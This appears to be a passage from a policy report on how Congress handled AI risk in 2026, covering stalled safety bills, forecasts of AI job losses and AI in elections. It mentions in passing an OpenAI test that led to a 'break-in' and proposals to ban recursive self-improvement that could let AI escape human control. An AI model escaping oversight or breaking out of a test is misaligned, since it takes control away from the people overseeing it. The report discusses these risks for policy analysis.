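Republican leaders publicly rejected the alarm. President Trump called it a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that AI companies could police themselves, in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He warned that a moratorium on development would cost the country its lead over China. China had been the reason members of his party listened to testimony about superintelligence fifteen months earlier, but it was now his main reason not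 to act on such warnings. Several Senate Republicans said that AI regulation barely came up at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

Other Republicans wondered what the companies stood to gain. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist at a New York University mathematics institute. Downing saw "a false sense of urgency" and pointed out that any executive predicting doom could stop the work at their own company. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big businesses of wanting regulation to hold back smaller competitors.

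A fairly good reply to Downing is that a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals without making anyone much safer, so its chief executive can sincerely want a rule that binds them all. Knott's argument is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was emailing congressional offices on September 9 to ask for a safety law, and large companies can usually afford rules that small ones cannot. But neither argument works against Coxon, who had given up his shares, and the break-in had happened whatever anyone's motives were.

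Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, wanted Congress to act soon. He said there had been "warning shots" and feared a "Chernobyl moment" that seriously harmed people. That would be the kind of focusing event Birkland studied, and Obernolte hoped to pass a law before one happened. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex to rush. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called it "so straightforward" compared with fixing the federal debt.

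Josh Hawley's response was the most likely to produce new information. He wrote to Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the break-in, and he asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. He called the test that led to the break-in "reckless". An investigation can establish what a company knew and when, although it doesn't change the law. Members who had only Coxon's post to go on could argue about little except whether to believe him.

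### What happened to the bills

LaCasse reports that sources close to the Senate negotiations said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for a bill that Amy Klobuchar was working on with Ted Cruz and John Thune. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Both accounts can be true. As Kingdon would have expected, the senators already had a proposal when the resignation gave them a reason to return to it.

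The negotiators discussed giving AI developers a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could then ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The provision on state laws reopened the dispute that had defeated the moratorium. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

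The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety lost momentum in less than three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would do nothing before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

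The table lists the main proposals of that month.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | How far it had got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Make large developers publish safety plans; freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Too little support in mid-September |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | Require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models | Introduced, but not close to passing |
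| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Sponsors pressed leaders for a vote |
| Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) and Thune (R), Senate | Impose a duty of care; override state AI laws | Talks at a standstill by September 29 |
| Sanders (I) and Casar (D), both chambers | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced September 3, without a text |
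| Lawler (R) and Gottheimer (D), House | Set standards for identifying AI agents on a network and cutting them off | Sponsors promoted it in mid-September |

At least three of these efforts began before Coxon resigned. Sanders and Casar had announced theirs five days earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft in June, and the Klobuchar bill followed an earlier bill. Coxon's warning mostly brought attention to members' existing proposals. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), for example, describes Hawley and Blumenthal using the moment to press congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

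Every sponsor was also short of time. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. Even if all 435 representatives had believed Coxon, they would have struggled to pass a frontier AI law in four days. The lack of a vote in September is therefore weak evidence of what they believed, though the lack of one in July 2025 or at any time in the following year is better evidence of their priorities. In November, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Republican-led Congress had mostly promoted AI development and passed no law restricting it.

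### The call for a committee on AI

The proposal that spread furthest after September was for a select committee on AI, a panel that Congress sets up for one subject. It would not regulate anything. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan committee, and a release from his office lists national security, workers, children, elections and energy among the issues it should examine. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico joined the call on September 29, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster were pressing for a similar committee with the power to compel testimony.

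After Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea of a special congressional committee on AI became part of the contest for Senate Democratic leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was moving too slowly. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) suggests a select committee with enough resources to keep up with AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with incoming committee chairs. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American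 Progress, argues for a joint committee specifically to deal with AI that automates AI research.

At the June 2025 hearing, members of a committee on China asked about China even when a witness was trying to talk about something else. A committee on AI might have less need to approach loss of control through another subject, and its members could follow up on an unanswered question like Tokuda's at the next meeting.

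There are also good reasons to doubt the select committee. Select committees usually investigate and recommend, while standing committees keep the power to send bills to the floor. Some House members already disliked the prospect of sharing their jurisdiction. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong favored the committee because it would "do that work for me", sparing other offices from learning much about AI, even though those offices would still have to vote. Secrecy is another danger. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy group, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that Schumer's closed forums in 2023 were a serious mistake and that the next round of work should be done in public.

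### Did the attention last?

A monthly count of hearings, speeches and bills would be the best test of whether attention lasted, but the large collection of hearing transcripts described earlier ends in January 2024. Rougher evidence suggests that attention lasted for at least three months and survived an election. In late November, senators were still arguing over how to organize work on AI. On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the incoming majority said AI's rapid growth demanded action.

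It's much less clear that the September warnings sustained this attention. Van Hollen's plan cited recent cyber disruptions, so newer events may have renewed the attention each time it began to fade. The leadership contest also gave both candidates a reason to talk about AI, regardless of whether Coxon quit. Voters had given Democrats another motive. In exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the election as support for AI guardrails. But the polling question combined AI and data centers, so someone angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Hickenlooper's letter also mixes these concerns, moving from energy bills and farmers' water to the risk of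 a catastrophe within a few lines.

The content of the proposals is better evidence of a change. In June 2025, Moran was the only member of the China committee to ask about AI that does its own research, and he asked mainly about keeping it from the Chinese. By November 2026, Hickenlooper wanted the Senate to consider banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and Van Hollen wanted to prohibit forms of it that could let AI escape human control. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to overcome an objection to such a ban. They would also need the signature of the president, who had called the danger a hoax.

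## Jobs: what lawmakers predict and what the employment data show

Lawmakers worried about AI's effect on jobs for years before they tried to estimate it. In 2023, Blumenthal called job loss his biggest nightmare but gave no figure or date, and local officials surveyed around that time said only whether they expected more jobs or fewer. By late 2025, people in Washington were giving figures, but these differed widely. One Senate committee's minority staff warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, while government statisticians expected total employment to grow by about 5 million over almost the same decade.

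### How ChatGPT produced a figure of 97 million

The high figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, told his staff to look into the question, and they asked ChatGPT.

The staff started from a federal database that lists 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, how far AI and machines would be able to automate each task within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly, or fully. They combined the ratings into one score per occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as minor ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023. The total across all occupations was 97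 million displaced workers.

Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation with three core tasks and two minor ones. Suppose also that the model scores the core tasks 1 (fully automatable), 0.5 (partly automatable) and 0 (not automatable), and the minor tasks 1 and 0. Core tasks count double, so the occupation's score is (2 × 1.5 + 1) / (2 × 3 + 2), or 50%, and the method counts 50,000 jobs as lost.

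The result is about 64% of the roughly 152 million jobs employers reported in 2023, including 89% of fast food and counter workers, 83% of customer service representatives, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses.

One weakness is that the ratings are only a language model's predictions about the next ten years. GPT-4.1 has no track record of forecasting what machines will do in 2035, and the method doesn't check its ratings against anything that has already happened. A slightly different question might have produced a total of 60 million or 120 million.

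The bigger mistake is to treat a share of tasks as a share of jobs. The staff measured something close to occupational exposure. To get from exposure to employment, one also has to know how much of the work customers will want once it is cheaper:

new employment = old employment × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Here s is the share of the labor that AI takes over and g is the growth in the amount of work customers buy. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the hours in an audit. If clients order as many audits as before, accounting firms need 40% fewer accountants. If audits get cheaper and clients order two-thirds more of them, the firms need as many accountants as before (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1.0). The Senate staff's method in effect sets g to zero in every occupation. This usually exaggerates job losses, but it understates them when g is negative. For example, if clients use a chatbot instead of hiring translators,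 the occupation can lose more jobs than its exposure alone would cause.

The ratings also leave out whether automation would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow it, and whether patients would accept it in place of a nurse. The total doesn't count new jobs.

The staff admitted much of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future. Sanders was less cautious, saying "I am afraid it may be an underestimate", according to Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025). But little of his program depends on the figure. The staff recommended a tax on robots, a 32-hour week, a higher minimum wage and the repeal of a 1947 law that restricts unions. Someone could favor the last three without expecting AI to replace any workers.

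### Warner, the White House and the official projections

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a narrower prediction in late 2025. He put unemployment among recent college graduates at 9% and warned that it could reach 25% within two or three years. His prediction is easier to test than the Sanders figure because it is about unemployment itself and has a close deadline. But the rate depends on who counts as a recent graduate, so a test would have to use one measure throughout. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which counts graduates aged 22 to 27, put the rate below 6% that year.

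The White House played down the danger. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that apocalyptic predictions of job loss were overhyped. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that November that the labor market might go quiet for a while, because companies whose workers had become more productive with AI might not need to hire new graduates. He was conceding part of Warner's point, since young people could then struggle to find work even if hardly anyone was losing a job.

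Congress can also consult official projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In August 2025 the Bureau projected that total employment would rise about 3%, from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034. It expected customer service jobs to shrink by about 5% and accounting jobs to grow by about 5%. The Bureau relies heavily on past trends and assumes that new technology usually changes occupations gradually, so its projections would probably miss a sudden change.

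The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the economy for Congress, studied AI in December 2024 and found its effect on employment very uncertain. In early 2026, the office forecast unemployment of about 4.6% for that year, falling slightly by 2028.

The Sanders figure covers only jobs that disappear, while the Bureau's projection is the change after new jobs are added. Both could be right only if the economy created about 100 million new jobs in a decade.

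### Low unemployment and few layoffs

The headline figures for late 2026 do not look like mass displacement. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that unemployment fell to 4.0% that month, the lowest rate since January 2025. But the news was bad for job seekers, because the economy lost 6,000 jobs when economists had expected it to add about 90,000. The government also cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000.

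Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Lower immigration probably explains a good part of this, since an economy with fewer new workers needs fewer new jobs. A graduate who stops looking for work and goes back to school also drops out of the count. So the 4.0% rate is strong evidence against a prediction that a fifth of workers would be out of work and looking for jobs by now, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect.

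Layoffs were also close to a record low in October, when employers laid off or discharged 1% of workers, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both the kind of office work that people expect AI to take first.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate AI caused 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month nationwide for all reasons. Over a similar period, construction jobs linked to data centers, which end when the buildings are finished, ran 319,000 above their normal trend.

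The count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, and companies have motives to overstate or understate AI's role. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales, while a company worried about its reputation may prefer to talk about restructuring. The monthly figures also swing sharply, falling from a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's abilities did not decline over those months, so the drop probably reflects a change in how companies explained their layoffs.

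Lawmakers sometimes use layoff figures more loosely than this. A jobs report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, cites more than 1.1 million announced layoffs in 2025. That total covers every cause, including government cuts and falling sales, so it is very weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

### Jobs that employers never fill

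A company can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 people answering phones, and 200 of them retire or leave for other jobs each year. It normally hires 200 replacements. After buying an AI system it hires 100, and a year later it has 900 people on the phones. It has announced nothing, so Goldman's count doesn't change. None of its former employees is unemployed because of AI, but 100 applicants who would normally have been hired were not.

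Small changes in hiring can therefore outweigh all the layoffs. Employers were hiring at a rate of 3.4% a month in October, which is roughly 5.4 million people. If AI led them to hire just 4% fewer, that would be about 216,000 fewer hires in a single month, more than Goldman's layoff count for three and a half years. (The number of jobs would fall by less, because many hires only replace someone who has moved to another company.)

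*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, looked for these missing jobs. The researchers estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

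The fall of 700,000 is more reliable than the gap of 1.5 million, which depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Neither number separates AI's effect from other causes. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the heavy hiring of the pandemic years, which left many companies with more office staff than they needed.

Slower hiring hurts young people trying to enter the workforce, but among people who lose jobs to AI, workers aged 35 and older are hit hardest, and finding new work takes about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

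### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence on young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from the same line of research that the Senate staff had drawn on, but they then looked at what had happened to employment in each group.

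The authors found no sign of widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The change came mainly from less hiring, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

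The 19% figure is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share who lost work. For example, if 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but 10 become electricians instead of programmers, the groups become 90 and 110. The first is then 18% smaller than the second, though nobody is out of work. Shifts like this may account for part of the result, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% below its 2022 level. They still fared badly compared with every older age group, where employment grew.

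Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know whether AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of it predates ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) go further and call the whole diagnosis flawed. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies found less hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Britain from 2022 onward. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so it cannot have caused any decline that began that spring or summer.

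However, the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and computer jobs. Occupations where AI replaces tasks have also done worse than those where it assists with them, which we would not expect if interest rates were the cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

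In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. This is almost the reverse of the Stanford finding, in which employment changed but base pay did not. The two findings may be compatible, because Edlich and Slok averaged across workers of all ages in each occupation, which would mostly hide a drop in employment among people in their early twenties.

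France's central bank, the Banque de France, reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total employment. This resembles the Stanford result, even though France has very different labor laws. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young workers in general.

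Employers give a more positive account. Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* draws on a survey of nearly 1,500 executives in spring 2026. Of those whose companies had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Payroll records are better evidence than executives' recollections, and such a survey can give a firm that hired two extra people the same weight as one that hired 2,000 fewer. Growing companies may also be quicker to try AI, so AI may not be the reason they hired more.

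### Why employment runs behind ability

AI changed much faster than any of these employment figures. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high.

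The Stanford data ends in June 2026, so it misses the last few months of that increase. Even the November jobs report mostly reflects decisions that managers made with older models in mind. Before a company decides not to replace someone who leaves, it has to hear about a new model, test it, get its lawyers' approval, connect it to its files and change who does what. Only 25.0% of American workplaces use AI at all, according to Goldman's figures from a Census Bureau survey, and 28.2% expect to within six months.

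An employment figure from 2026 therefore partly reflects what AI could do in 2024 or 2025. A senator who concludes from 4.0% unemployment that current AI can't replace many workers is overlooking this lag. The opposite mistake is to read 41.3% as the share of freelancers about to lose their income, because a project on the index comes with a clear brief and ends with a file to hand over, whereas much paid work consists of finding out what the client wants.

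The business cycle may cause a longer delay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs on earlier waves of automation. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover. Companies seem to put off painful reorganizations until they have to cut costs anyway. If AI follows this pattern, a calm labor market in a growing economy is weak evidence about the eventual losses. Lawmakers would see most of those losses in a recession, when tax revenue is falling and unemployment is already rising.

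### What economists expect

Briggs estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, he and a colleague had estimated job losses at 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14%. Both job-loss estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In the McKinsey study *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs within a decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the 11 million could move without much retraining.

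Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has long doubted the larger claims about AI. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a Washington Post newsletter, reports that he now thinks "10 percent job displacement within the next decade is likely". But Acemoglu is quoted as saying that AI would definitely be able to do "10 percent of tasks, 10 percent of jobs" within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim treated this claim about what AI can do as a prediction of how many people it will displace, much as the Senate staff did with ChatGPT's ratings. Acemoglu's statement is still a notable shift for a skeptic, and he said the past year's progress had surprised him.

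He also called it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But Amodei's May 2025 warning, as the Senate staff quote it, was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% over a longer period, one to five years. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs in September 2026, and that in one of them AI removes a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years.

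Acemoglu was among more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, who signed a statement in July 2026. They warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They did not estimate job losses. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it set out no principle for the government to follow.

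The Goldman and McKinsey estimates are roughly a seventh to a ninth of the Sanders figure. The two mainstream forecasts are fairly close together, which is some reason to trust them, but both assume that AI will spread through the economy at roughly the speed of earlier technologies. If the statement's scenario comes true, that assumption would make both estimates too low.

### Scoring the predictions

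Most of these predictions are definite enough to test, but it is still too early to score most of them.

| Prediction | Date it falls due | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's staff: AI and automation could replace 97 million jobs | October 2035 | Not yet decidable |
| Warner: graduate unemployment could reach 25% | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Not yet decidable |
| Amodei, quoted by Sanders's staff: unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2030 at the latest | Not yet decidable; too early at the short end |
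| Sacks: apocalyptic predictions are overhyped | None | Too vague to score; consistent with the record so far |
| Hassett: a quiet labor market, with fewer graduates hired | None | Right in direction, but he gave no size |
| Congressional Budget Office: unemployment of about 4.6% in 2026 | End of 2026 | Too high, judging by November's 4.0% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 5.2 million more jobs | 2034 | Not yet decidable |

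The CBO forecast is the only one with a number that can already be checked against the data, and it is hardly about AI, since it also rests on immigration, tariffs and interest rates. The forecast by Sanders's staff is harder to test because they wrote that AI "could" replace 97 million jobs. If it replaces 5 million by 2035, they can say that they described only a possibility. The fair test is whether 97 million was a reasonable figure to publish, and their method did not justify it.

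The early data are compatible with almost any forecast, including the Sanders figure of 97 million jobs lost over ten years. Spread evenly, those losses would be about 800,000 a month, while Goldman estimated AI's net drag on employment in the affected industries at about 11,000 a month in June 2026. But new technologies rarely spread evenly. If the losses doubled every year and added up to 97 million after ten, the first year's losses would be 97 million / 1,023, or about 95,000, which is less than Goldman's rate of 132,000 a year. On this path, however, half of all the losses would come in the tenth year, which is hard to believe.

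Warner's prediction will be the first real test of a lawmaker's forecast, and at the moment it looks too high. For it to come true, unemployment would have to rise enormously among graduates while the rest of the country was close to full employment. Young people who can't find office work also tend to take other jobs, which keeps them out of the unemployment figures. A recession in 2027 could quickly raise unemployment, and Warner might then be right about the number with AI responsible for only part of it.

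Hassett's remark has held up better than the more dramatic forecasts on either side. He described weak hiring and few layoffs, and several of the studies found the same. But he presented this as a passing phase, and the gap for young workers in the Stanford data has been widening for years.

### Bills to count what nobody counts

To reduce this uncertainty, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. The count of unfilled positions would be the most useful part, because it would include the hundred unfilled phone jobs in the insurer example, which appear in no existing statistic. It would also be the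 hardest to report accurately, because a manager who leaves a job empty may be considering AI, the budget and next year's sales together.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced another bill that December with John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that under the bill, federal surveys would cover how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most. The Labor Department would hire AI experts, follow workers as they move between affected jobs, and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on their use of AI would be voluntary. Three other senators, two of them Republicans, have co-sponsored the bill.

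Banks, who chairs the HELP subcommittee on employment, held a hearing on the subject in July 2026. The witnesses mostly played down mass unemployment and talked about workers who would need new skills. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested two ways to collect better data. Employers already report each worker's wages to the government, and she wanted them to add the worker's occupation, which would show which jobs were growing or shrinking. She also wanted the government to link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay. The Stanford researchers have to infer AI's effect from an occupation's exposure to AI. Linked records would let them compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, though that comparison could also mislead, since companies that adopt AI early may have been growing faster anyway.

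Carol Rogers, who directs a business research center in Indiana, asked for standard definitions. Changes in definition make figures hard to compare. In November 2025, for example, the Census Bureau broadened its survey question to cover AI use in any business function, so its 25.0% figure for late 2026 isn't directly comparable with figures from before the change.

Lawmakers can easily support a bill to collect data because it doesn't commit them to a view of how many jobs AI will take. Sanders's staff, who published the highest forecast in Congress, also wanted companies to report layoffs due to automation, as Banks does. But Banks was still asking colleagues for support almost eight months after he introduced his bill, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, new survey questions take a year or more to produce a usable trend. If Warner's forecast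 of 25% comes true on his schedule, the surveys will probably start measuring AI's role only after it has happened.

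## Elections, children and local news: what lawmakers expected and what followed

Most of the forecasts about jobs can't be checked for years, but in May 2023 senators also worried about harms that could come sooner. They expected trouble in the 2024 election, and they didn't want AI to hurt children the way they thought social media had. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota cited a forecast about what would happen to local newspapers by 2025.

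### What Hawley and Klobuchar feared

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri began with a month-old paper by researchers at MIT and Google, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. They had found that a language model trained on the news a group of people follows can predict the group's answers to survey questions. Hawley asked what would happen when companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors used such predictions to work out how to steer voters. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. He thought people would adapt, as they had to Photoshop, but that this would be like Photoshop "on steroids". In the headline of its press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), Hawley's office put election integrity ahead of everything else he had raised.

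After ChatGPT gave her staff a made-up polling place, Klobuchar expected "all kinds of misinformation" about candidates, polling places and election rules.

Neither senator said how many votes AI might change. Researchers would need different evidence to test each senator's fear, because they can count false content that appears in public, but a campaign that quietly tailors its messages to each voter may leave no traces.

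### AI in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the world's 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. A California candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out what he typed.

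For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as a speech slowed down to make Kamala Harris sound drunk, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election.

The cost argument is weaker for someone who wants a thousand fakes, because at a few hundred dollars each they would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand is better for that case. People mostly believe and share false stories that fit what they already think, so additional fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans and persuade few others.

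The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also told Parliament that AI had not meaningfully affected the results of the 2024 elections. It said this was because there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw such content often already agreed with it. Its researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases in the British general election (Carter, *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*). They found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount (Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*). An earlier count found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (King's College London, *AI-enabled influence operations*), but it was bound to be too low because some of the 112 had not taken place yet.

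The case closest to Klobuchar's fear was a phone call in January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the hoax during the campaign, and a jury acquitted the consultant in 2025.

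### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI was much more common in campaigns. The journalism institute Poynter counted $187 million in spending to promote AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 that year. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. By late October, trackers had identified more than 200 AI-generated ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Examples in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) include defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. In November 2025, a Republican rival's campaign released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff, one of the thirteen who had questioned Altman.

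AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked very well. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, won his Senate race even though he was among the most heavily deepfaked candidates in the country. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

This is limited evidence, because Republicans lost all over the country, so most Republican ads of any kind ran in losing campaigns. If the deepfakes lowered Talarico's vote share by one percentage point, nobody could tell from the result. But the midterms are evidence against roughly what the most worried people had predicted, that a large budget for AI fakes can decide an election by itself.

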